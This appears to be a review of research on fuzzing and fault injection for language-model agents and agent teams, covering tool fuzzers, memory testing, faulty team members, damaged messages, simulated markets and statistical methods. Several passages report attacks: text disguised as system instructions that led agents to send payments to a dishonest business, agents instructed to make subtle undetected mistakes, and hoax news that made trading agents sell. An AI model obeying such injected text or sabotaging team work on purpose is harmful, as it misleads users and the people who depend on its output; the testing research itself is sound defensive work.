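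For crashes, which need no judge, ToolFuzz's only advantage was efficiency. It found 41 distinct errors with 3,297 requests, while the simpler methods found 38 with 28,824 requests and 42 with 20,440.

Milev and colleagues also tested whether the errors ToolFuzz found could be used to improve tool documentation. They gave a model the faulty requests, had it rewrite the documentation, and measured how many tasks an agent then completed. On a set of file-management tools, the success rate rose from 22% to 33%, compared with 30% when the model rewrote the documentation without the faulty requests. On a GitHub task set, the rate rose from 63% to 69%, compared with 65% without them. The faulty requests therefore helped, but much of the improvement came from the rewriting itself.

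*LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) achieved a much lower false-alarm rate on a different target. The fuzzer tests LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI, which are Python libraries for building agents. A fault in these libraries usually raises an exception rather than crashing the program as a memory error can in C, and mistakes by the caller raise the same exceptions.

In LogicHunter, one language model writes a short test program for each function, based on the source code and examples from real projects. Another repairs programs that don't run, and a third writes harder variations and adds a check of what the result should be. One such check showed that a LlamaIndex store of facts kept two copies when a program added the same fact twice. The code meant to prevent this stored each fact as one type of Python sequence and searched for it as another, so it never found a match.

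LogicHunter generated about 40,000 tests. Ordinary code removed duplicates and obviously faulty tests, leaving 3,259 failures for the judge, a model that can search the source code and documentation and run small experiments. LogicHunter reports a bug only if four independent sessions with the judge all agree. It found 40 new bugs, 32 of which produced a wrong result without raising an unexpected exception. Developers confirmed 30 of them and had fixed 26.

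Two developers labelled 1,000 failures by hand to measure the judge separately, and 28 of the failures were real bugs. The table compares several ways of judging the failures, with results averaged over five runs for methods that use a model.

| Judge | Reports that were real bugs | Real bugs caught | Other failures wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every failure counts as a bug | 2.8% | 100% | 100% |
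| GPT-5-mini, given the test and the error | 12.4% | 94.6% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.2, given the test and the error | 29.3% | 59.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.2, given the documentation as well | 29.0% | 65.7% | 4.8% |
| LogicHunter's judge, using GPT-5-mini | 91.2% | 72.1% | 0.2% |

Giving a model tools and requiring agreement improved the results more than using a stronger model. Without the rule that four sessions must agree, the share of reports that were real fell from 91% to 67%. With the rule but no tools, the share stayed at 91%, but the judge caught only 36% of the real bugs. FLARE's second model plays a similar role to the four sessions, but its two models discuss each case and read the same shortened log, so one could lead the other to a wrong conclusion.

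We can't work out FLARE's false-alarm rate from these figures, because it depends on how common real failures are, and nobody has measured that for FLARE's 16 applications. GPT-5.2 wrongly reported only 4.2% of the 972 harmless failures, but there were only 28 real bugs, so most of its reports were wrong. If half of the cases had been real bugs, about 93% of the same judge's reports would have been correct.

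Long and colleagues also tried LogicHunter's judge on the output of other test generators, a comparison missing from FLARE's evaluation. They adapted four generators, including Fuzz4All and TitanFuzz, none of which reported a bug with its own oracle. They then ran LogicHunter's judge on the 506 plausible failures from those tools, checked the results by hand, and found one real bug, which LogicHunter had also found. In this case, LogicHunter's better tests mattered as well as its better oracle.

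### Rules that define the correct result

Giving each change its own expected result can solve FLARE's difficulty with changing requests. U-Fuzz, a fuzzer for agents with long-term memory, does this (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*). It starts from a saved copy of an agent's memory and a question about something in it. It can rephrase the question, which shouldn't change the answer, or ask about something the memory doesn't contain, in which case the agent shouldn't supply a fact. It can also update, delete or add a memory and keep the question unchanged.

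In U-Fuzz, rules choose what to change and determine what the agent should do. A model may reword the question to make it read naturally, but it doesn't decide whether the result is valid. U-Fuzz runs the original and changed versions on separate copies of the memory, which provides the control that FLARE lacks. It keeps changed versions that retrieve new memories or new combinations of them, and it never uses failures to guide the search.

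The researchers compared U-Fuzz with four other strategies on four memory systems. Each strategy had 8,000 valid runs, and the table gives the average number of distinct failures over three campaigns.

| Memory system | Random changes | A model writes and selects | A model ranks the changes | Coverage only | U-Fuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 23.3 | 27.7 | 45.3 |
| A-Mem | 21.7 | 29.7 | 35.7 | 31.3 | 73.3 |
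| Graphiti | 18.7 | 27.3 | 23.3 | 30.3 | 62.0 |
| MemOS | 15.0 | 26.0 | 25.3 | 30.0 | 53.7 |

A model that chose the tests freely did better than random changes, but usually a little worse than simple coverage guidance. U-Fuzz found about twice as many failures as the best alternative on three of the four systems, even though it reached hardly more of the stored memories than the coverage-only search. On Mem0, U-Fuzz reached 62% of the entries and the coverage-only search reached 59%. As in the chess experiment, reaching a part of the system is weak evidence that the test has tried the difficult ways of using it.

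The counts include cases in which the system ranked an outdated memory above the current one, even when the agent's final answer was right, so they overstate how many mistakes a user would notice. In a smaller experiment with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, U-Fuzz had access to only the final answers and still found more failures than the random search or the model that chose freely.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, apply a similar division of labour to teams of agents. A program, not a model, reads the source code and lists each agent's permitted tools, the tools it shouldn't use, and the agents to which it can hand over a conversation. Each becomes an item for the tests to cover. A model writes a user request that should trigger the item without naming the tool or agent. It has up to five attempts and receives the result of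 each one. An attempt succeeds only if the record of the run shows the tool call or the handover, so no model has to judge the log.

In one team, a general assistant was supposed to transfer users to a Spanish-speaking colleague if they preferred Spanish. The first three requests failed to trigger a transfer because the assistant answered them itself. The fourth asked for a reply in Spanish or to be connected to someone who could help in Spanish, and the assistant transferred the user. Here the model invents new situations and improves them using feedback, steps that FLARE leaves out.

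On ten teams, with GPT-4.1 mini as both tester and agent, the requests triggered 54 of 75 permitted tool uses and 36 of 48 handovers. The researchers' own inventory of the ten teams lists 65 permitted tool uses and 41 handovers, and the researchers don't explain the difference. Requests meant to tempt an agent into using a forbidden tool succeeded in 23 of 248 cases. Each experiment ran once, so the numbers could change on a repeat.

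The extraction program appears to have created the 248 prohibitions by treating every tool that a developer hadn't given to an agent as forbidden. In each of the ten teams, the number of forbidden agent-tool pairs equals the number of possible pairs minus the permitted ones. More than half of the prohibitions (132) belong to a single team of 12 agents. An agent that tries to call a tool nobody gave it has made a mistake, but it hasn't necessarily broken a rule that a developer wrote.

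That team of 12 is the largest of the ten. The experiment's tools were all stand-ins that recorded each call without doing any real work, so one agent's tool calls could not change what another agent found later.

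## Experiments that disturb larger groups of agents

In distributed software, many machines cooperate over a network, and what one does affects the others. Engineers test such software by breaking parts of it on purpose, a practice called chaos engineering. According to *ReliabilityBench* (2026), it grew out of Netflix's Simian Army, a set of tools that caused failures in the company's live systems. Jepsen, which tests distributed databases, cuts the links between machines while clients read and write, then checks whether the recorded answers fit the guarantees that the database's developers give. The oracle is a statement of what must stay true during failures, so it works for any fault the tester chooses.

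Other tools differ mainly in what they break. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists NetEm, which delays, drops, duplicates or corrupts network traffic, and Gremlin, which disturbs messages between the services within one application. Lineage-driven fault injection comes closest to a search, because it targets the dependencies whose loss is most likely to spoil the result.

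People usually still decide what to break. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri, 2025) describes ChaosEater, a tool that leaves this decision to language models. It works on Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. The models write the requirements, write and run the experiment code, and repair the system if it fails. Human engineers and other models judged the resulting cycles to be reasonable. But the first paper on the tool, *ChaosEater* (2025), lists serious limits: it worked only in development environments, could repair only the Kubernetes configuration, and had a limited ability to discover weaknesses. ChaosEater automates a procedure that engineers already follow, and there is little evidence that it finds faults they would miss.

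### How often undisturbed teams fail

A failure after a disturbance is weak evidence that the disturbance caused it if the team often fails anyway. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) reports failure rates between 41% and 86.7% for undisturbed teams of agents across seven popular frameworks. If a team fails 60% of the time undisturbed, three disturbed runs will all fail about 22% of the time even if the disturbance has no effect.

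The researchers also sorted the failures into 14 types, and a later version of the work covers 1,642 annotated runs. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in an earlier set of about 200 runs, about 42% of failures were specification problems, 37% were misalignment between agents, and 21% were problems in checking the result. These are shares of the observed failures, and the agent teams came from frameworks of early 2025, so neither these shares nor the overall failure rates should replace a current team's own baseline.

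Later catalogues don't supply that baseline either. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds that agents that agree too early are more likely to ignore later corrections. It covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often early agreement is harmless. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) replaces the single universal list with failure names derived from each system's own records.

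The better solution is to run the same task with and without the disturbance. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) does this for five agent systems and ten types of fault, in 275 runs including fault-free controls. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) also records matching disturbed and undisturbed runs, but people must compare them by hand.

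### One faulty member

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent in each of six teams of two to five agents. In two teams, the agents passed work from one to the next. In another two, they talked back and forth as equals, and in the last two, one agent ranked above the rest and judged their work.

A language model, GPT-3.5, produced the faults in two ways, without warning to the other agents. In the first, it read an agent's instructions, listed ways to do the job badly without the other agents noticing, and rewrote the instructions to include them. In the second, it intercepted the agent's messages and by default replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones.

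The tasks were programming, trick arithmetic, translation and judging answers, each scored from 0 to 100. Scores fell by an average of 23.7 points in the teams that worked in a line, 10.5 in the teams of equals, and 5.5 in the teams with a judge. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the teams with a judge, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods, and doesn't explain the difference. Only two teams were tested for each structure. One team of equals and one line team ran only the programming task, where scores fell most, so the ranking may partly reflect the mix of tasks.

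Some planted errors improved the results, by up to 12.1% when a team of debaters judged answers. In one programming task, the planted error led a second agent to ask for a correction, and the rewrite also removed an existing bug. In three teams, scores rose when the share of wrong lines in a message went from 40% to 60%, because the other agents then noticed the problem. But a comment stating that a bug had been fixed was enough to make all six teams accept code that still contained it. A search that only made the disturbances larger would therefore miss some of the most harmful ones.

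Rewriting an agent's instructions lowered scores by 18.2 points when the teams ran on GPT-4o, compared with 11.4 on GPT-3.5, because the newer model was better at following the instruction to make subtle mistakes. Altered messages cut the programming score of one team arranged in a line from 76.2 to 40.9. Telling each agent to challenge the others and adding an agent to inspect every message brought the score back up to 73.8.

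### Lost and damaged messages

A team can also fail when every member works properly but a message between them doesn't arrive intact. Zhou and colleagues tested this on three workflows of two to four agents. In the first, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to a deciding agent. The second adds a direct route from the worker to the deciding agent. In the third, a supervisor instructs one worker and checks the evidence itself.

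The researchers chose the faults. They dropped the request to the worker, or they dropped the evidence it was handing over, delayed it past a deadline, removed part of it, corrupted it, or sent an old copy. They ran 100 tasks on three models, three times for each combination, with a matching undisturbed run. Of the 15,882 runs in which the fault took effect, 80.2% failed.

That figure includes tasks that the team would have failed anyway. A fairer measure counts only tasks where the matching undisturbed run succeeded. On that measure, faults ruined 96.5% to 97.2% of runs in the first and third workflows, and 36.8% to 61.6% in the workflow with the direct route, depending on the model.

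Part of this gap comes from the set-up. The direct route carries its own copy of the evidence, which the fault never touches. For some tasks the scoring also requires the expected evidence to have arrived, so a run can count as a failure even when its final answer is right. Zhou and colleagues show one such run, in which the verifier accepted a message with three missing fields and the answer was still right. Removing the only copy of evidence that the scoring requires will nearly always produce a failure.

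Some teams could recover by getting the lost information again. When the fault removed the result of a tool call in shop-administration tasks, the worker was often still browsing and could fetch another table. Of 110 such runs on one model, 82 received a later table, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. Switching to the workflow with the direct route rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching models rescued at most 4.5%.

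This helps to explain an apparent conflict with the planted-member experiment, in which teams with a judge at the top did best. Zhou and colleagues' supervisor did as badly as the line, but it had only one worker, whereas the judges in the other experiment usually saw several versions of the answer. A second source of the same information seems to protect a team, and a tester can't tell from a label such as "hierarchical" whether the team has one.

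AgentChaos, a tool that Tan, Sun and colleagues released in 2026, disturbs the replies that agents receive from their language model. Its developers wrote 65 fault settings and tried them on five agent systems with four models. The share of tasks solved fell by up to about 50 percentage points. The worst faults were less obvious ones, such as cut-off and empty replies, which spread through a team silently. The partial messages in Zhou and colleagues' experiment were similarly hard to notice, and 76% of failures there gave no immediate sign of trouble. Attempts to diagnose AgentChaos's cut-off replies from the records succeeded only 4.3% of the time.

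Companies are starting to recommend such tests. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* advises developers to run fault-injection experiments on agent systems at least once a month. In all these experiments, however, the groups are small and each fault comes from a fixed list or recipe.

### Markets with hundreds of agents

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) is much larger. It simulated one market of 132 agents (33 customers and 99 businesses) and another of 400 (100 customers and 300 businesses). Each customer's agent looks for a restaurant or contractor that meets every requirement at the lowest price. It can search, exchange messages, receive offers and pay. The researchers ran each experiment five times and measured consumer welfare, which is the value of the orders that met customers' needs minus everything customers paid.

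The researchers wrote the changes themselves. In one experiment, they raised the number of search results an agent received from 3 to 100. Welfare in the larger restaurant market fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The customers' agents chose badly, and most contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Showing buyers more prices also did harm in the smaller market of *Agent Bazaar*, but there it drove the sellers into a price war.

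In another experiment, some businesses' descriptions included fake awards, invented reviews, alarming claims about competitors, or text disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of it. GPT-4o and two small open models did not, and the fake instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. Every model also favoured the first offer it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time.

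Despite the number of agents, these are mostly failures of one agent at a time. In the welfare formula, a customer's result depends only on that customer's own purchase. A tester could show the preference for first offers with one customer's agent and three scripted businesses. The preference could affect the whole market, since businesses would gain more from answering quickly than from improving what they sell. But the simulated businesses didn't learn between rounds, so this experiment couldn't show that effect.

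### Failures that need the group

A tester can separate the two kinds of failure by giving one agent the same inputs with no other agents present. If it still makes the mistake, the group isn't needed to cause it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents that are each safe alone may be unsafe as a group. They describe several ways a group can fail. For example, agents can confirm one another's errors, or fail together because they run on similar models.

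The clearest experimental example involves traffic congestion. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents choose between two identical roads in each of 60 rounds. If n agents take a road, the trip on it lasts 20 + 80 × n/50 minutes, so an even split gives everyone a one-hour trip. In each round, all agents saw the same message. The researchers tested four versions of the message and ran the experiment ten times with each.

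| Daily message | Median average trip |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the road that was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 minutes |

With the warning, about 96% of the agents stayed on one road. When 47 agents are on one road and 3 on the other, the trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, while an agent that switched alone would need 26.4 minutes. Hardly any agents switched, and none of the ten groups spread out across the two roads when the researchers continued the runs to round 100. Avoiding a road that others are about to crowd is sensible for one driver, and it fails only because 50 agents running on the same model make the same choice.

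How harmful the warning looks depends on the comparison. It added 30 minutes to the trip compared with the tip alone, but agents who received no message did just as badly, because nearly all of them switched roads every day. Agents choosing by coin flip would have averaged 60.8 minutes, better than any of the four groups. Claude Haiku and Gemini moved in the same direction after the warning without locking in to one road, and so did the original model when it was allowed to reason at length. Twelve groups of people stayed close to an even split.

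Giving agents different inputs can help. When the researchers gave the warning to only 12 of the 50 agents and travel times to the rest, trips were shorter than when all 50 got the warning or all 50 got travel times. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a similar pattern with a service that has recovered from a shortage. Agents with the same information made the same choice and left capacity unused. Giving each agent private random numbers brought their losses close to those of agents choosing independently.

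Smaller experiments also found that such failures depend on the conditions the group shares. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), seven agents running on very small models competed for a resource that could serve between one and six of them. More sophisticated agents helped or hurt depending on the ratio of the resource's capacity to the number of agents. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that language-model agents coordinated no better than people or simple rules when sharing a limited resource.

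Copied errors are another failure that needs several agents. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single false claim in teams built with six frameworks and followed it as the agents reused one another's messages. They describe the spread with a formula borrowed from the study of epidemics. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i currently relies on the claim. In the next round it becomes

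(1 − δ) × sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − Π(1 − β × sⱼ)]

The product Π runs over the agents whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that a colleague who relies on the claim passes it on in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. For decentralised teams, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. An agent that reads messages from one misled colleague therefore has a 37% chance of adopting the claim in one round, and an agent that reads messages from three has a 75% chance. The fitted curve ends with an average adoption rate of 98%.

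The researchers derive an early-warning rule from the formula. A small error should grow if β × ρ exceeds δ, where ρ measures how densely the agents read one another. If everyone reads everyone else, ρ is the number of agents minus one, so with the fitted values even two agents would reinforce an error. In a strict one-way line, ρ is zero and the rule predicts no sustained growth. The error can still pass down the line, though, and with δ close to zero each agent keeps it. The fitted curve for layered teams ends at 92%.

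The formula fits the measurements well, but the researchers chose separate values of β and δ for each structure, so it describes the spread better than it predicts how a new team will behave. It also assumes that each message is an independent attempt to persuade. The behaviour of the drivers on the two roads suggests that agents running on the same model may instead all accept a claim or all reject it.

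A misled agent doesn't always pass on a false claim. In *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), agents repeated a planted answer about 80% of the time. Correct information can also counteract false claims. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found that groups with faulty members were more reliable when their agents ran on language models than when they were conventional programs.

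The experimental evidence on runaway loops is thinner. *FLARE* found one in a team of four, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in deployed systems that includes runaway loops and endless retries. The catalogue shows that loops happen in practice, but not how often or which disturbances set them off. The evidence on mixed groups is also preliminary. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) cites early experiments in which agents that cooperated when alone or among copies of themselves drifted away from cooperative norms when they interacted with agents running on other models.

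### Who writes the disturbances

The main controlled experiments on groups vary widely in size.

| Experiment | Agents in a run | Author of the disturbance | Repeats | Does the failure need the group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 2–5 | GPT-3.5, following a fixed recipe | Models at temperature zero | Partly: others miss one agent's error |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2–4 | Researchers | 3 | Partly: a message fails between agents |
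| Ezaki and colleagues | 50 | Researchers | 10 | Yes: congestion |
| BazaarBench | 100 | Researchers | 3 starting markets | Mostly no: sellers promise one item twice |
| Bansal and colleagues | 400 | Researchers | 5 | Mostly no: buyers choose badly |

No published experiment appears to have had a language model invent disturbances for a large population of agents and then use the results to invent better ones. The closest is Kahani and Bagherzadeh's experiment, in which a language model revised user requests for teams of up to 12 agents. The revisions were mainly meant to exercise the teams' tools and handovers, not to make the teams fail.

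Some projects have parts of a fuzzer for agent populations. *LLM-empowered Agents Simulation Framework for Scenario Generation in Service Ecosystem Governance* (2025) describes a closed loop that generates and verifies scenarios. One agent turns the rules of a field into executable logic, and another writes extreme scenarios, such as a policy change or a surge in demand. The loop verifies that a scenario makes sense, whereas a fuzzer's feedback shows which scenarios make a population fail. *Emergence World* (2026) provides a simulated society that runs for long periods. Researchers can introduce sudden scarcity or an infrastructure breakdown, then watch whether the damage spreads and whether the population recovers.

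Cost is one obstacle to joining the parts. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (2026) stress-tests a simulated digital currency with attacking agents that can devise strategies nobody scripted. Each step takes 45 to 90 seconds with language models and milliseconds with a conventional simulation. The researchers therefore used the models to discover scenarios, then ran the large experiments with simple programs that imitate the models, at about a thousandth of the cost. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* uses the same shortcut to repeat each condition 100 times, and reports that the imitation's accuracy followed nearly the same path as that of the real agents.

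But an imitation reproduces only the behaviour its rules describe. Ezaki and colleagues compared their drivers with simple programs that learned from past travel times. These programs could not represent the sentence containing the warning, so they behaved the same with and without it.

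## What carries over from programs to agent populations

Nobody has yet run the full loop on a large agent population, so the case for doing so rests on what happened with programs. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When test inputs have to be well formed and meaningful, language models write better ones than random methods do.
2. Perturbations of an agent population have to be well formed and meaningful.
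3. Language models should therefore write better perturbations than random methods do.

The experiments on compilers and protocols support the claim about test inputs, but only in comparison with random changes. Kitten, which uses a classical method and good seeds, beat Fuzz4All, so a model doesn't reliably beat a well-prepared classical fuzzer. *FLARE* gives some direct evidence for the claim about perturbations. The two classical Python fuzzers in its comparison changed their inputs byte by byte, which caused formatting failures that cut off the exchange between agents. But the applications were simple, and one of the fuzzers still covered most of the orders in which the agents were allowed to speak.

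The conclusion is also weaker than it seems. Random text is an easy baseline for a model to beat, and in the U-Fuzz experiment on agent memory, a search that followed hand-written rules found about twice as many failures as a model that chose its tests freely.

The premises also leave out four things that fuzzers for programs could rely on: runs were quick and took little compute, the same input usually gave the same result, coverage showed which inputs were worth keeping, and a crash was unmistakable. Agent populations offer none of these in the same form.

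### Plausible perturbations

A compiler rejects "hnt x = 5;" and reports an error, but a market of agents has no such check. If a notice announces that all payments are now in seashells, the agents will still respond to it, and the tester will learn nothing from the resulting failures about a market that anyone plans to run.

One way to keep perturbations plausible is to copy real events. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested how three language models trade a single stock after false news. They replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets, including the fake press release in 2000 that cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. All three models sold their whole position every time they were given that release.

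Copying a real hoax too closely can weaken the test, because the models may have read about the event. One of the hoaxes was a false report that hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. With the original wording, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in 28% of cases, and most of its other replies named the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. When Wang and Saxena replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", it sold in 96%. In fuzzing terms, the real hoax is a seed and the changed name is a mutation.

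Code can partly check invented events. If every perturbation named the account that causes it and the channel it uses, the platform's permissions would block an ordinary trader from posting an official notice. The tester can also compare the size of an event with the historical record, as Wang and Saxena did when they set one wave of selling to produce a fall like that of the 2010 flash crash. For a stricter check, people who know the market could try to pick out the invented events from a mix of real and invented ones. Nobody seems to have tried this on perturbations for agents.

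A plausibility filter can also be too strict. Programs that didn't compile still exposed compiler bugs, and attackers may do implausible things. Before a major news agency's account falsely reported explosions at the White House in 2013, a tester might well have rejected that scenario as far-fetched. It seems wiser to filter events by whether someone could cause them, and to estimate their likelihood separately.

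### The same perturbation, different runs

Software testers call a test flaky if it passes on one run and fails on the next with no change to the program. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* compares agents to flaky tests, and adds that developers may be unable to tell whether a failure came from a real defect or from chance in sampling.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much results vary between runs. They ran coding agents built on three models through 500 programming tasks, ten times per configuration, for a total of 60,000 runs. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model choose the same words every time, didn't make the results repeatable. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then diverged by a few words about how to search the code, after which one run broke the program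 and the other fixed it.

One agent had a 34.4% chance of solving a task on a single attempt. It solved about 53% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 15.5% on all five, so on roughly 37% of tasks, five attempts would give a mix of passes and failures. A tester who ran each of these tasks once with a perturbation and once without could easily mistake a chance difference for an effect of the perturbation.

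The remedy is to compare failure rates across many runs. Let p₁ be the failure rate without the perturbation and p₂ the rate with it. The number of runs needed in each group, or arm, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For failure rates of 2% and 6%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.076 / 0.0016, or about 370 runs in each arm. The number of runs needed rises steeply as the effect gets smaller, as the table shows.

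| Failure rate without perturbation | Failure rate with it | Runs in each arm, about |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 3,800 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,100 |
| 2% | 6% | 370 |
| 2% | 10% | 130 |
| 2% | 20% | 45 |

Some agent tests are already on this scale. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes a test suite that typically repeats each scenario more than 200 times per model, enough to detect a rise from 2% to about 8%. *ReliabilityBench* used 1,280 runs across all its configurations and reports that precise estimates of rare failures need 10,000 or more.

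A run of one market with 50 agents counts as one observation in the formula, because each agent's behaviour affects the others. The runs also need to start from different saved states. If all 370 start from the same one, the result applies only to that market on that day.

Matching each perturbed run to an undisturbed one with the same starting state removes some noise, but less than it would with ordinary software, because two runs on live models soon diverge even under identical conditions. A statistical test on single pairs doesn't solve this. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) compares two versions of several coding agents with McNemar's test, a standard test for paired outcomes. The test treats each outcome as fixed, so it can't measure how much a repeat would differ. The researchers therefore reran some configurations.

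A fuzzer can't run every candidate perturbation 370 times. It could try each one 20 times and keep those that produce at least three failures. If the undisturbed failure rate is 2%, that rule keeps fewer than 1% of harmless perturbations and 96% of those that cause failure in 30% of runs. It also discards almost 90% of those that raise the rate to 6%, so quick screening finds large effects but misses most modest ones. The perturbations that pass need a new set of runs, because they were selected for their high failure rates in screening, and chance will have inflated some of those rates.

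Reid and colleagues warn against treating an absence of failures in simulation as evidence of safety, since rare failures are easy to miss. They consider deliberate interventions a better way to look for them than many repetitions under normal conditions. For example, a disturbance that raises a failure rate from 0.1% to 20% makes the failure visible in a few dozen runs. But the 20% rate applies only to the disturbed market, and the tester still has to judge how often such a disturbance will occur.

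### What counts as new

AFL keeps an input that reaches new code, and the program's code gives it a fixed list to compare against. Agents have no such list, so testers have to make one. A model wrote FLARE's list, and *AgentAssay* proposes its own coverage measures, arguing that nobody had defined any for agent execution.

Randomness makes the choice of what to record more important. A useful record might include which kinds of agents traded, whether anyone broke off a deal, and which platform rules came into play. If the fuzzer recorded the agents' words, every run would look new and the pool would fill with noise. Almost no run would look new if it recorded only whether the market survived.

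A measure of how close the population came to failing may work better still. Wang and Saxena recorded the deepest fall in price during each simulated hour, and counted a fall of 5% or more as a crash. A fuzzer could keep a perturbation that produced a 4% fall and build on it, much as AFL kept the file whose first byte was right. Each measure steers the search towards one kind of failure, so the tester would need several. The fuzzer should also rerun a promising perturbation a few times before adding it to the pool, to avoid keeping ones that scored well by chance. Because the fuzzer's results determine its later tests, its final tally has the same adaptive bias as that of any coverage-guided campaign.

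### Deciding whether a run failed

The most dependable oracle for agents is an invariant, a rule about the state of the system that should hold whatever the agents write to one another. According to the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), ReliabilityBench uses a related idea, counting two runs as equivalent if they leave the system in the same final state, even if their text differs. Because their simulated stock had a constant true value of $100, Wang and Saxena could measure a crash exactly. Ordinary code can check rules like these on every run with very little compute, but it will miss any failure that nobody wrote a rule for.

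*Metamorphic testing* checks a relation between the results of several runs when nobody knows the correct result of any one of them. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) recommends it for software built on language models. In a market for phones, renaming the traders shouldn't change the average price, and increasing the supply shouldn't raise it. Because the runs are random, these relations hold only between averages, so testing them requires the sample sizes above.

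Metamorphic tests also raise false alarms. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) includes a manual check of 937 broken relations, of which at least about 40% were not errors. Most of the false alarms arose because it is hard to change a sentence without changing the right answer. Relations based on quantities or ownership should raise fewer false alarms than those based on wording.

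A language model can judge things that neither kind of rule can express, such as whether a seller misled a buyer, but it is not dependable enough to decide alone. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), four models looked for the first mistake in 47 failed coding runs and 10 successful ones. The two newest, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each named a mistake in 8 of the 10 successful runs. A run can contain a real mistake and still succeed, so these may not all be false alarms. The older models named mistakes in fewer successful runs (4 for GPT-5.5 and 3 for o3) but found none in some of the failed runs (11 for GPT-5.5 and 13 for o3). Claude Opus 5.5 read 40 of the runs under the same rules, but in a format meant for human annotators. It found no mistake in any of the 10 successful runs or in 11 of the 30 failed ones.

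A sensible approach uses invariants to detect failed runs, undisturbed runs to check whether the perturbation caused the failure, and model judges to sort the failures and suggest new invariants. A person then reviews any suspected failures that no rule can confirm.

### Shrinking a failing run

A fuzzer's failing input usually contains much that has nothing to do with the failure. Delta debugging removes the irrelevant material automatically. It cuts the input into parts, tests each part alone and the input without each part, and keeps any smaller version that still fails. It repeats this with smaller parts and stops when removing any single element makes the failure disappear.

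Delta debugging assumes that one run is enough to show whether a shortened test still fails. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) adapts the method to two systems that behave differently each time: software that assigns lifts to passengers, and a simulated wheeled robot. The basic version runs each shortened test 30 times. It then uses one statistical test to check that the failure is still about as frequent, and another to check that it is still the same kind of failure.

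To save runs, another version tries a shortened test once and accepts the cut if the familiar failure appears. If it doesn't appear, the program uses 30 runs to check whether the cut removed the cause, and if so, it goes back to an earlier version of the test. This method was faster in the typical case on every scenario, though often not by a statistically significant margin.

The shortened tests for the lifts also reproduced the original failure more often than the full tests did. Valle and colleagues say this is because shortening removed events that had pushed some runs off course. Part of the gain comes from the method itself, which rejects cuts that clearly make the failure rarer. The gain is still useful, because a failure that appears nearly every time is much easier to study.

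For agents, the easiest things to cut from a failing test are sentences of the perturbation, the number of agents that receive it and the size of the population. Thirty runs are enough to check a cut only if the failure is common. A failure that occurs in 6% of runs will be absent from all 30 about one time in six, even if the cut removed nothing important.

Removing turns from the history is harder, because later messages refer to earlier ones. Shen and colleagues left the history whole and restarted each failed coding run from many points along it, 331 times per run on average. This gave them the agent's chance of success at each point, and the step where that chance fell furthest was the best candidate for the cause. The four judges picked that step in only 7 of 188 answers. The researchers also tested 95 steps that the judges had labelled, and 64 of them showed no fall. In many runs no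 single step accounted for even half of the loss, so a search for one cause can fail because there isn't one.

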